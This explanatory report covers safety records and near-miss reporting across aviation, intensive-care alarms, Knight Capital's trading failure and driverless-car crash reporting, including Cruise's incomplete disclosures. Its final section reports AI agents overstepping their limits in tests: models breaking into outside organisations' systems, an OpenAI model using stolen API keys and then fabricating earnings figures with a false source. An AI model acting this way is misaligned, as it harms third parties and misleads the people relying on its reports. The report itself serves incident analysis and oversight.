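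The FAA could not have worked out how likely a collision was from any of these counts. There were 85 very close encounters without a collision, so the rule of three puts the chance of a collision in each below about 3.5%. At 26 encounters a year, that bound allows almost one collision a year, which is too loose to be useful. The radar data were more useful for showing where the aircraft came close and how high they were flying. In the 13 months to 30 January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at least once.

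The written reports were far fewer, but they explained more. The NTSB read 13 reports that NASA had received since 2010. Four problems that featured in the accident each appeared in more than one report: poor communication with controllers, one controller doing two jobs, helicopters flying too high, and trouble on the approach to runway 33. The reports were in NASA's public database, but people would have had to know what to look for to find them.

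### Why the records did not lead to action

The FAA had access to most of these records, but its national analyses combined all the traffic at each airport. By that measure Washington looked ordinary, with 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th out of 257 airports. Including airliners that never met a helicopter hid the local problem, and the 900-foot cut-off hid the lowest encounters. ASIAS analysts noticed some risk around two bridges over the Potomac but could not see such alerts closer to the runways.

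Another FAA tool was meant to identify individual encounters by searching radar data for aircraft on risky paths. It sends the worst cases to human reviewers. From June 2022 to May 2025, it flagged 874 cases around the airport, or about 24 a month. The reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years.

Overload seems an unlikely explanation, since the reviewers had 24 cases a month. The NTSB found that they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. This was a poor way to judge danger in Washington, where controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, so a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without anyone breaking a rule.

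The helicopter operators often did not know that they had been involved. The crew of a helicopter without TCAS may never hear that it set off an alert in an airliner, and the FAA had no regular process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been triggering alerts.

The Army was even less informed, because it did not take part in ASIAS or routinely request FAA data. Pentagon policy required it to monitor flight data, but nobody had funded a programme for its helicopters. The brigade that flew the Black Hawk had received no hazard reports from its pilots in the year before the accident. Fear of punishment probably does not explain this, since the NTSB found little sign that the pilots were afraid to speak up.

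PSA Airlines had a working safety programme but no access to the FAA's radar counts. Its pilots had to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories, the only kind they could receive near the runway. Data the airline sent to ASIAS took three to six months to appear in the programme's charts.

Confidentiality encourages companies to contribute to ASIAS, but it also limited accident investigators' access to the data. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can request data only about specific US airline accidents, and the programme's board must approve each request. The NTSB therefore could not have searched the database for warning signs before the collision. After the collision, it received only summaries of the pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports.

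Controllers at the airport formed a working group in 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. The group studied the evidence and rightly proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members recall raising the idea more than once, and one remembers hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no written record of the requests or any answer.

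In 2022 the group used the flagged radar encounters to propose marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office turned down the proposal because the agency used that term only for places on the ground.

Collecting records did not ensure that anyone analysed them for the right risk. The controllers did analyse some of them, but it made no difference because nobody with the power to move the route was required to respond. Joseph Kelly's question about the emergency pumps stalled at Babcock & Wilcox in much the same way.

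Sandman's warning about hindsight applies here too, but the case against the FAA does not depend on it, because the controllers had identified the place in advance. Anyone who compared the helicopter chart with the approach path could also have worked out the 75-foot gap without near-miss data. The FAA could have made this comparison during the yearly chart reviews that its own rules required, but it could not produce any record of those reviews.

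A simpler log might have helped that night. Until the tower dropped the requirement in 2023, its supervisors had to write down when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airliners. The NTSB thinks dropping it made supervisors less likely to consider the risks of combining the jobs. It also found that enough staff were on duty that evening to keep the jobs separate.

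### What the NTSB recommended and the FAA changed

The final report contains 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern the records:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such events and their locations.
- It should promptly tell operators when their aircraft have been involved in a near collision or set off a resolution advisory.
- Towers should log each decision to combine another job with that of the controller who handles takeoffs and landings, and give the reason.
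- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots do not file reports.

The NTSB also wants the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic organisation shares safety data with outside operators. A public database would let an airline, the Army or a local controller check the FAA's conclusions. The FAA would not have to respond to them, but published evidence would probably be harder to ignore than an informal proposal.

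After the collision, the FAA changed the helicopter route sooner than it changed how it handles safety data. It restricted helicopter flights immediately and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB. In April it published a national review of helicopter routes that used radar, TCAS and near-collision data, but the review left out Washington, which was to be studied separately. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, partly to make sure it acts on lessons from near misses.

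By January 2026 the FAA had removed all of Route 4 from the Washington helicopter chart. It had also marked cautionary areas where helicopters and airliners are likely to meet, much as the controllers had proposed in 2022.

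## Unheeded alerts in hospitals and at a trading firm

The FAA stored its radar counts of close encounters in databases, and nobody on duty was waiting for them. Alerts from hospital monitors and trading systems go straight to staff who can act at once but can still miss them. Intensive care nurses hear so many alarms that they stop responding to some. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital received 97 emails about a software fault before it cost the firm more than $460 million.

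### A month of alarms in intensive care

An intensive care monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading passes a set limit or its software detects an abnormal rhythm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every signal, setting and alarm from five adult units at a San Francisco university hospital in March 2013. They included silent alarms, which appear on the screen as text.

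The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in 31 days. Of these, 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers then labelled all 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types that the hospital considered important enough to sound. They had seven views of the heart's electrical signal, often with blood pressure and oxygen readings, and could check the medical record. They labelled an alarm for a stopped heart false, for example, if the patient's arterial pressure had not dropped. When two nurses separately labelled the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

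| Alarm | What should set it off | Number | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5 or 6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Quivering without distinct beats | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least six fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least six such beats at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
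| Ventricular bradycardia | At least three slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

The 88.8% applies only to these six types, not to all 2.5 million alarms. One patient produced 45% of the labelled alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

Many true alarms were no more useful than the false ones. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

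Poor signals caused few of the false alarms. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one of the seven views showed a clear heartbeat, so software that used all seven could have avoided most of them. Settings were another problem. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the standard limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

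### Evidence that alarm fatigue kills

In 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. That summer, a 60-year-old man with a head injury died at another hospital, according to the Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). His monitor had signalled a racing heart and falling oxygen for about an hour before staff responded, by which time he had stopped breathing.

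The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In 36 cases someone had wrongly switched an alarm off, possibly because of alarm fatigue. In 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere. The Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common of several other contributing factors but does not say how many cases involved it. The 80 deaths are therefore not a count of deaths from alarm fatigue.

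National totals are no more precise. The Joint Commission gives 566 alarm-related deaths in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database from January 2005 to June 2010. ECRI (2013), a non-profit that studies medical technology, gives 216 for the same period. The totals may differ because ECRI counted only reports from manufacturers, while the database also takes reports from hospitals. Both figures are probably too low, because hospital staff do not report every error.

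Individual investigations make a good case that alarm fatigue has killed patients, but nobody has measured how the risk grows with the number of alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not even agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

The Joint Commission set hospitals an alarm-safety goal in 2003 but dropped it in 2005 because it thought the issue had received enough attention, according to its *R3 Report* (2013). It introduced a new goal in 2014, and its *National Performance Goals* (2025) for 2026 still require hospitals to make alarms safer.

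### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

The simplest remedy is to adjust the alarm limits. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, describes a US study in which changing heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% led to 43% fewer alarms that needed no action. The study reported no loss of safety, though a small study could easily miss a rare emergency that the new limits failed to detect.

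*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Melbourne of reducing the use of bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Hospital representatives voted beforehand that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days. Eighteen wards then either reduced their use of the alarms or tried to stop using them.

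Wards with fewer alarms had 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.89 fewer to 2.34 more. On the researchers' chosen one-sided test, the upper limit was just under 2, so the reduction narrowly passed. Eliminating the alarms did not pass, because the upper limit was 3.68, although patients on those wards reported less disturbed sleep. The wards met their targets for alarm use in only about half of the months meant to have reduced use and two-thirds of those meant to have none. The trial therefore supports using fewer alarms but leaves open whether wards can safely do without them.

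Software can also filter the alarms. Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, trained a neural network to separate true ventricular tachycardia alarms from false ones and tested it on 763 stored alarms. It filtered out 459 of the 536 false alarms, but also 51 of the 227 true ones. The share of alarms that were true rose from 30% to 70%.

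Most of those 51 were probably brief. If 7% of them lasted 30 seconds, as in Drew and colleagues' study, the filter would have hidden about four emergencies. This estimate is rough and draws on a different set of patients, but even one hidden emergency would be hard to accept. The researchers chose the filter's cut-off using a score that weights a missed true alarm the same as a false alarm let through. A hospital would want to weight missed alarms far more heavily, and would then have to accept more false ones.

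Better sensors can avoid part of this trade-off. In *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring*, a 2025 comparison, a wearable patch raised one false high-priority alarm and the standard monitor raised eight. The patch also detected 364 true high-priority events and the standard monitor 12, but 361 of the patch's detections were episodes of a very fast but otherwise normal rhythm. For ventricular tachycardia, both systems detected three true events, but the patch raised no false alarms and the standard monitor raised six. Low-priority false alarms were about equally common on the two systems.

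Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found that such gains varied, with little direct evidence that they lasted. Programmes that combined several measures were not clearly better than single measures.

### The 97 emails at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes what went wrong on 1 August in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

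The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

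In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August, some orders for the new programme arrived before the market opened. Between 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 opening, an internal system sent 97 error emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and read "Power Peg disabled".

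When the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

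Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The wording probably made the problem harder to notice, since "Power Peg disabled" could be read as confirmation that an old function was safely off. The SEC does not say how many similar emails arrived on a normal morning, so it is hard to judge whether 97 would have stood out. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the messages in its routine monitoring or by having a second person check the servers.

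The emails would still have been useful after 9:30, because they included the name of the function at fault. Instead, staff looking for the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Senior staff could also see huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alert or stop the orders.

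Knight had also received an earlier warning. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend drill, and on Monday one trading desk was still using the data to quote prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Like NORAD after test data reached its live displays, Knight concentrated on preventing the same mistake. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send out wrong orders.

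### What exchanges must record

In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, large alternative trading venues and some suppliers of market data. These organisations must act on three kinds of event: a system disruption, an unauthorised entry, and a system operating in breach of the law or the organisation's own rules. The table summarises the duties as of July 2026 from eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), the government's online text.

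| Event | Notice to the SEC | Notice to members |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Immediately, in writing within 24 hours, then updates and a final report | All members, promptly |
| Smaller, but with more than minimal impact | Same | Affected members, promptly |
| Disruption or intrusion with minimal or no impact | Summary every quarter | None |
| Breach of rules with minimal or no impact | None, but the organisation must keep a record | None |

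An exchange can delay telling members about an intrusion if telling them would endanger security or an investigation. The quarterly summaries seem a sensible way to handle minor failures, because the SEC receives a regular series of reports without having to take a call about each failure. NORAD had no such series for its false messages.

However, the rules would not have covered Knight's fault. Regulation SCI does not apply to ordinary brokers, and unused code does not count as an event until it disrupts something. The deadlines also start only when responsible staff have reasonable grounds to conclude that an event has occurred, so 97 unread emails would not start them. But exchanges must monitor their systems for possible events and have procedures for quickly alerting the responsible managers, which should make such emails harder to ignore.

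### How industrial plants limit alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have standards for alarms. The main ones are the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must indicate a condition that requires the operator to respond. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* concludes from this that a signal needing no response should not be an alarm.

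Engineers review each proposed alarm before keeping it. According to the consultancy exida, they document its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action, the time available and its priority. Process Online's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* gives the recommended maximum as three or four priority levels, with no more than 5% of alarms in the highest. Plants then check the system regularly against targets such as the average number of alarms a day.

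More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes is called a *flood*, which is too many for one operator to handle well. Process Online reports that many control rooms average one alarm a minute. If alarms arrived at random at that rate, about 42% of ten-minute periods would be floods. A full 16-bed intensive care unit with 187 audible alarms per bed per day would average about 21 every ten minutes, although no single nurse has to answer them all.

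The San Francisco hospital's alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm would have failed the industrial test because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. After the study, the hospital replaced the alarm with a silent message, which removes more than 4,000 audible alarms a month but only about 1% of the total.

Knight had the opposite problem, a condition that needed an urgent response but had no alarm. A review that only removes alarms would miss this kind of gap. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* reports that the chemical company Solvay also looked for missing alarms when it reviewed those at its Pasadena site.

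### Storing an event without interrupting anyone

Logging more events doesn't have to add to the excessive number of alerts staff already get, because a system can store an event without interrupting anyone. Drew and colleagues stored more than 2.5 million alarms without adding any sounds to the wards, and the hospital reduced noise by using the results to decide which alarms to silence. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* proposes a similar use of monitors' audit logs, to identify the alarms that matter most.

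Turning off an alert's sound is not always enough. Drew and colleagues point out that nurses still notice text messages on the monitor and have to decide whether to respond. Events that need no immediate response are better kept off the screen and left for a scheduled review.

A filter makes stored records more important, because someone has to check what it hides. Khanolkar and colleagues' network dismissed 510 alarms, of which 10% were true. A reviewer who checked a random 100 of them would find about ten true alarms, which would show that the filter was unsafe. If a reviewer checked 300 dismissed alarms and found no true ones, the rule of three would put the share of true alarms below 1%. A hospital that deleted the dismissed alarms could not do these checks. AI developers who use software to screen their models' transcripts need similar ones.

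Software should interrupt someone when certain stored events start to accumulate. One rejected order at Knight could have waited for a daily review, but software could have paged an engineer after the tenth identical message. If the emails arrived at an even rate, the tenth came at about 8:10, 80 minutes before the market opened. The engineer would also have needed a defined response, such as keeping the router disconnected until someone found the cause.

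## Crash and disengagement reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars store camera and sensor data as they drive, so their operators can often replay a near miss from several angles. US regulators see little of this material. Federal rules require a report only after a crash. For more than a decade, California counted how often a test driver or the software ended automated driving.

### Federal crash reports

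The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. As of May 2026, the order applied to 106 companies that make or operate automated vehicles. It covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A *Level 2* system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human has to pay attention throughout.

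Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Otherwise, a crash could go unreported because the driver took over just before impact. The table gives the triggers and deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
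| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not verified the claim. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

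NHTSA publishes the reports every month. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files include the company, the vehicle model, the type of road, what the car hit and a written narrative. Companies can ask to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Withholding the narrative matters most, because the narrative is where the company explains what its car did.

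The files also contain no mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Makers of privately owned Level 2 cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner tells them, so a company with good remote data can look worse than its competitors.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. The current rules give them five days and require updates only when they learn something new. Companies also no longer have to report many minor crashes, or Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports was glad the programme survived but objected that the new rules did little about underreporting.

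NHTSA kept the order unchanged in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) and said it was planning to turn the order into a regulation. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year. It declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would increase the burden on companies.

### Why disengagement counts misled people

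California began regulating tests of automated cars in 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a yearly count of *disengagements*, meaning times when the technology failed and switched off or a test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists used the counts to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported the most miles per disengagement in California, with 18,050, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, with 12,221. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles there and recorded six disengagements. At Waymo's rate it would have had about eight on average, and six or fewer 29% of the time by chance, so the ranking was little evidence that Baidu had the better car.

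The companies also decided which takeovers counted. Test drivers take over for many reasons, including courtesy and nerves. For its first report, Google, whose car project later became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to find out what the car would have done. It reported 69 takeovers for safety, and in 13 of them the simulated car hit something. The 13 are more informative than the 69 because they show how often the car came close to a crash, much as nuclear regulators estimate how close an event came to core damage. But the public had to trust Google's simulator for that count.

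A company could lower its disengagement count by testing on empty roads or by discouraging drivers from taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the figures did not show whether a car was ready for passengers. He had an interest in dismissing them, since Cruise had just come third, but he was right. The reporting requirement also stopped applying once a company moved from testing to a public service.

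California replaced this system on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the change the most significant update since 2018. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the new reports, which vary by permit type.

| Report | Tests with a driver | Driverless tests | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 5 days or monthly | 5 days or monthly | 5 days or monthly |
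| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, where a human had to take over |
| Cars immobilised on the road | None | Monthly | Quarterly |

The DMV can use the mileage to calculate rates. A system failure is also a narrower category than a disengagement, so reporting one depends less on the test driver's judgement. Oddly, companies stop reporting hard braking when they move to a public service and their cars begin driving the most miles.

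### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report, which draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people.

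The logging had worked, and the car's 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging. A contractor also photographed a trail of blood that night. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., and an engineer posted a message about the dragging at 3:45, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

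Cruise's senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the company for the first impact. They showed journalists a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. They planned to show regulators the full video and answer questions, but not to mention the dragging unless asked.

At the meeting with NHTSA, the presenter had connection problems, paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent the full video about two and a half hours later. But its written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form required "post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, and nobody who reviewed the draft discussed adding it.

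For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues if they had any news about the incident and the woman. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both parts of the question and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for it.

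Accounts differ on how much of the video the DMV saw. Its officials recall a video that ended when the car first stopped, and say they learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video, but that a poor connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. A search of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and one employee recalled a colleague saying afterwards that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

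A Cruise official also left out the dragging when telephoning the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, according to *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise* (Lincoln Daily News).

| Authority | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Not disclosing the dragging on 3 October | Immediate suspension of driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
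| CPUC | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete one-day and ten-day reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Justice Department | Giving NHTSA a false record | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was minor compared with the loss of the permits. Newsday reported that Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

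Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the criminal case, in which Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The law firm's conclusion deserves less weight because its clients were Cruise and General Motors and it did not interview the regulators. But its account of the paralegal's reports is convincing, and suggests that a company can file a false report without the person who writes it knowing it is false.

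Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. It also had to send NHTSA its mileage, software changes, safety measures and known traffic violations every 90 days, including those that had not led to a ticket. The settlement therefore gave NHTSA much of the information about ordinary driving that it does not routinely require from other companies.

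### Dangerous driving that hits nothing

Under the federal order, a crash requires a physical impact. An operator need not report that its driverless car entered a road the wrong way and other drivers swerved clear, or that the car braked hard and just missed a child. But the operator must report a crash between other road users if its car is alleged to have contributed, even if the car touched no one.

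NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints, news reports and videos. In October 2023, it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 became public partly because police were there. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so the federal order would not have required a report. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

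Fortune described these events in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). It also reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is strong evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about a rare situation such as a closed freeway, which makes up a tiny share of those miles.

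Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who observes an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices cover only violations that an officer sees. Safety recalls are another source of disclosure, because a manufacturer must tell NHTSA about a safety defect even if it has not caused a crash.

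### What the car has to record

Unlike the US reporting system, international rules require a log of some events that don't involve a crash. United Nations Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane without constant supervision. These cars must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre. They must also record collisions and severe failures. Each entry includes the time and, where relevant, a reason.

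If the car brakes in an emergency and misses a pedestrian, the log records only that the manoeuvre happened and when. An investigator would need other data to work out how close the car came to the pedestrian. The log must hold 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, and its main purpose is to establish whether the human or the system was driving.

A separate device, the *event data recorder*, stores more detail about the seconds around a crash. Under United Nations Regulation 160, it saves a record when an air bag deploys or when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. That is a deceleration of about 1.5 g, more than ordinary tyres can produce, so hard braking alone will not trigger a recording.

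### Whether near-crashes predict crashes

Requiring reports of near misses makes most sense if near misses help to predict crashes. In the *100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (2006), Dingus, Klauer and colleagues fitted cameras and sensors to 100 ordinary cars around Washington and recorded about 2 million miles of driving. They defined a near-crash as any event in which someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre. They found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash.

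Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used these data in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* and found that crashes and near-crashes tended to rise and fall together. Adding near-crashes made risky behaviour look somewhat less dangerous than crashes alone did, but made the estimates much more precise. The statistical error in a count of random events is about 12% for 69 events and about 3.5% for all 830.

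The ratio of 11 to 1 is an average of very different situations, however.

| Type of conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Single vehicle, such as running off the road | 24 | 48 | 2 |

Conflicts with a vehicle ahead made up half of the near-crashes but only 22% of the crashes. A company could halve its near-crashes by leaving more space in traffic without much changing its risk of running off the road. Most of the 69 crashes were minor, and Knipling (2015), in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects that such data mostly describe mild events unlike serious crashes. Heinrich's triangle has the same weakness, and counting each type of conflict separately would probably help here too.

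A driverless car may brake hard to avoid a child or because its software has mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle. The second event is a false alarm, though it can still cause a rear-end collision. A count of hard braking events includes both kinds, and a regulator that punished high counts would give companies a reason to make their cars brake less.

NHTSA is right that reporting near-crashes could be a heavy burden. It expects about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and allows two hours for each report. If near-crashes were 11 times as common and needed the same report, companies would spend about 120,000 hours a year on them, six times the current total for the whole programme. NHTSA could reduce this work by collecting the data as California collects its braking data, in spreadsheet rows that software can largely fill in from the car's logs. It could also ask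 for mileage, and request video only for the events that look most dangerous.

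## AI developers' records of their own models' unauthorised actions

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It produces a detailed record of its actions, which the developer often keeps even when nothing goes wrong. In July 2026 the American developer Anthropic searched its stored records and found that its Claude models had broken into the computers of three organisations, beginning in April. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

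### What a run leaves behind

The main record is the *transcript* of what the model read, wrote and did during one run, including its instructions, its *chain of thought* (reasoning that it writes out as it works), each *tool call* (a command to a browser or another program) and the result. Computers that carry the model's traffic can also keep a network log of the addresses it contacted.

A model's final answer can be very misleading on its own. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was asked to find earnings figures for a California county. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that it used an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, without authorisation. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* adds that the model took keys from public code repositories and tried to sign up with temporary email addresses. One key worked but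 did not give access to the figures, so the model made them up and attributed them to the website it had been asked to use. The tool calls show what happened, but anyone who read only the answer would have seen a plausible number with a source.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep such records and give them to incident investigators on request. It emphasises tools and chains of thought because both can help explain why an agent did something harmful. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system so much that the computer became unusable.

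Network logs are useful because the model does not write them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. It had asked a similar question on 10 August and received no answer. In its account of the intrusions, Anthropic concedes that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that at least some logs existed.

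A software setting can prevent a log from being made at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag that disabled the filters on conversations with outside contractors and stopped the system from recording which conversations the filters would have caught. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody could find the worrying ones without going back through them. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and the problem lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

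### Three intrusions, then a fourth

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, identified three intrusions the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The transcripts had been in storage for months before anyone checked them for intrusions. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to its own cases, whereas Washington and Moscow had each discovered the danger of test data separately.

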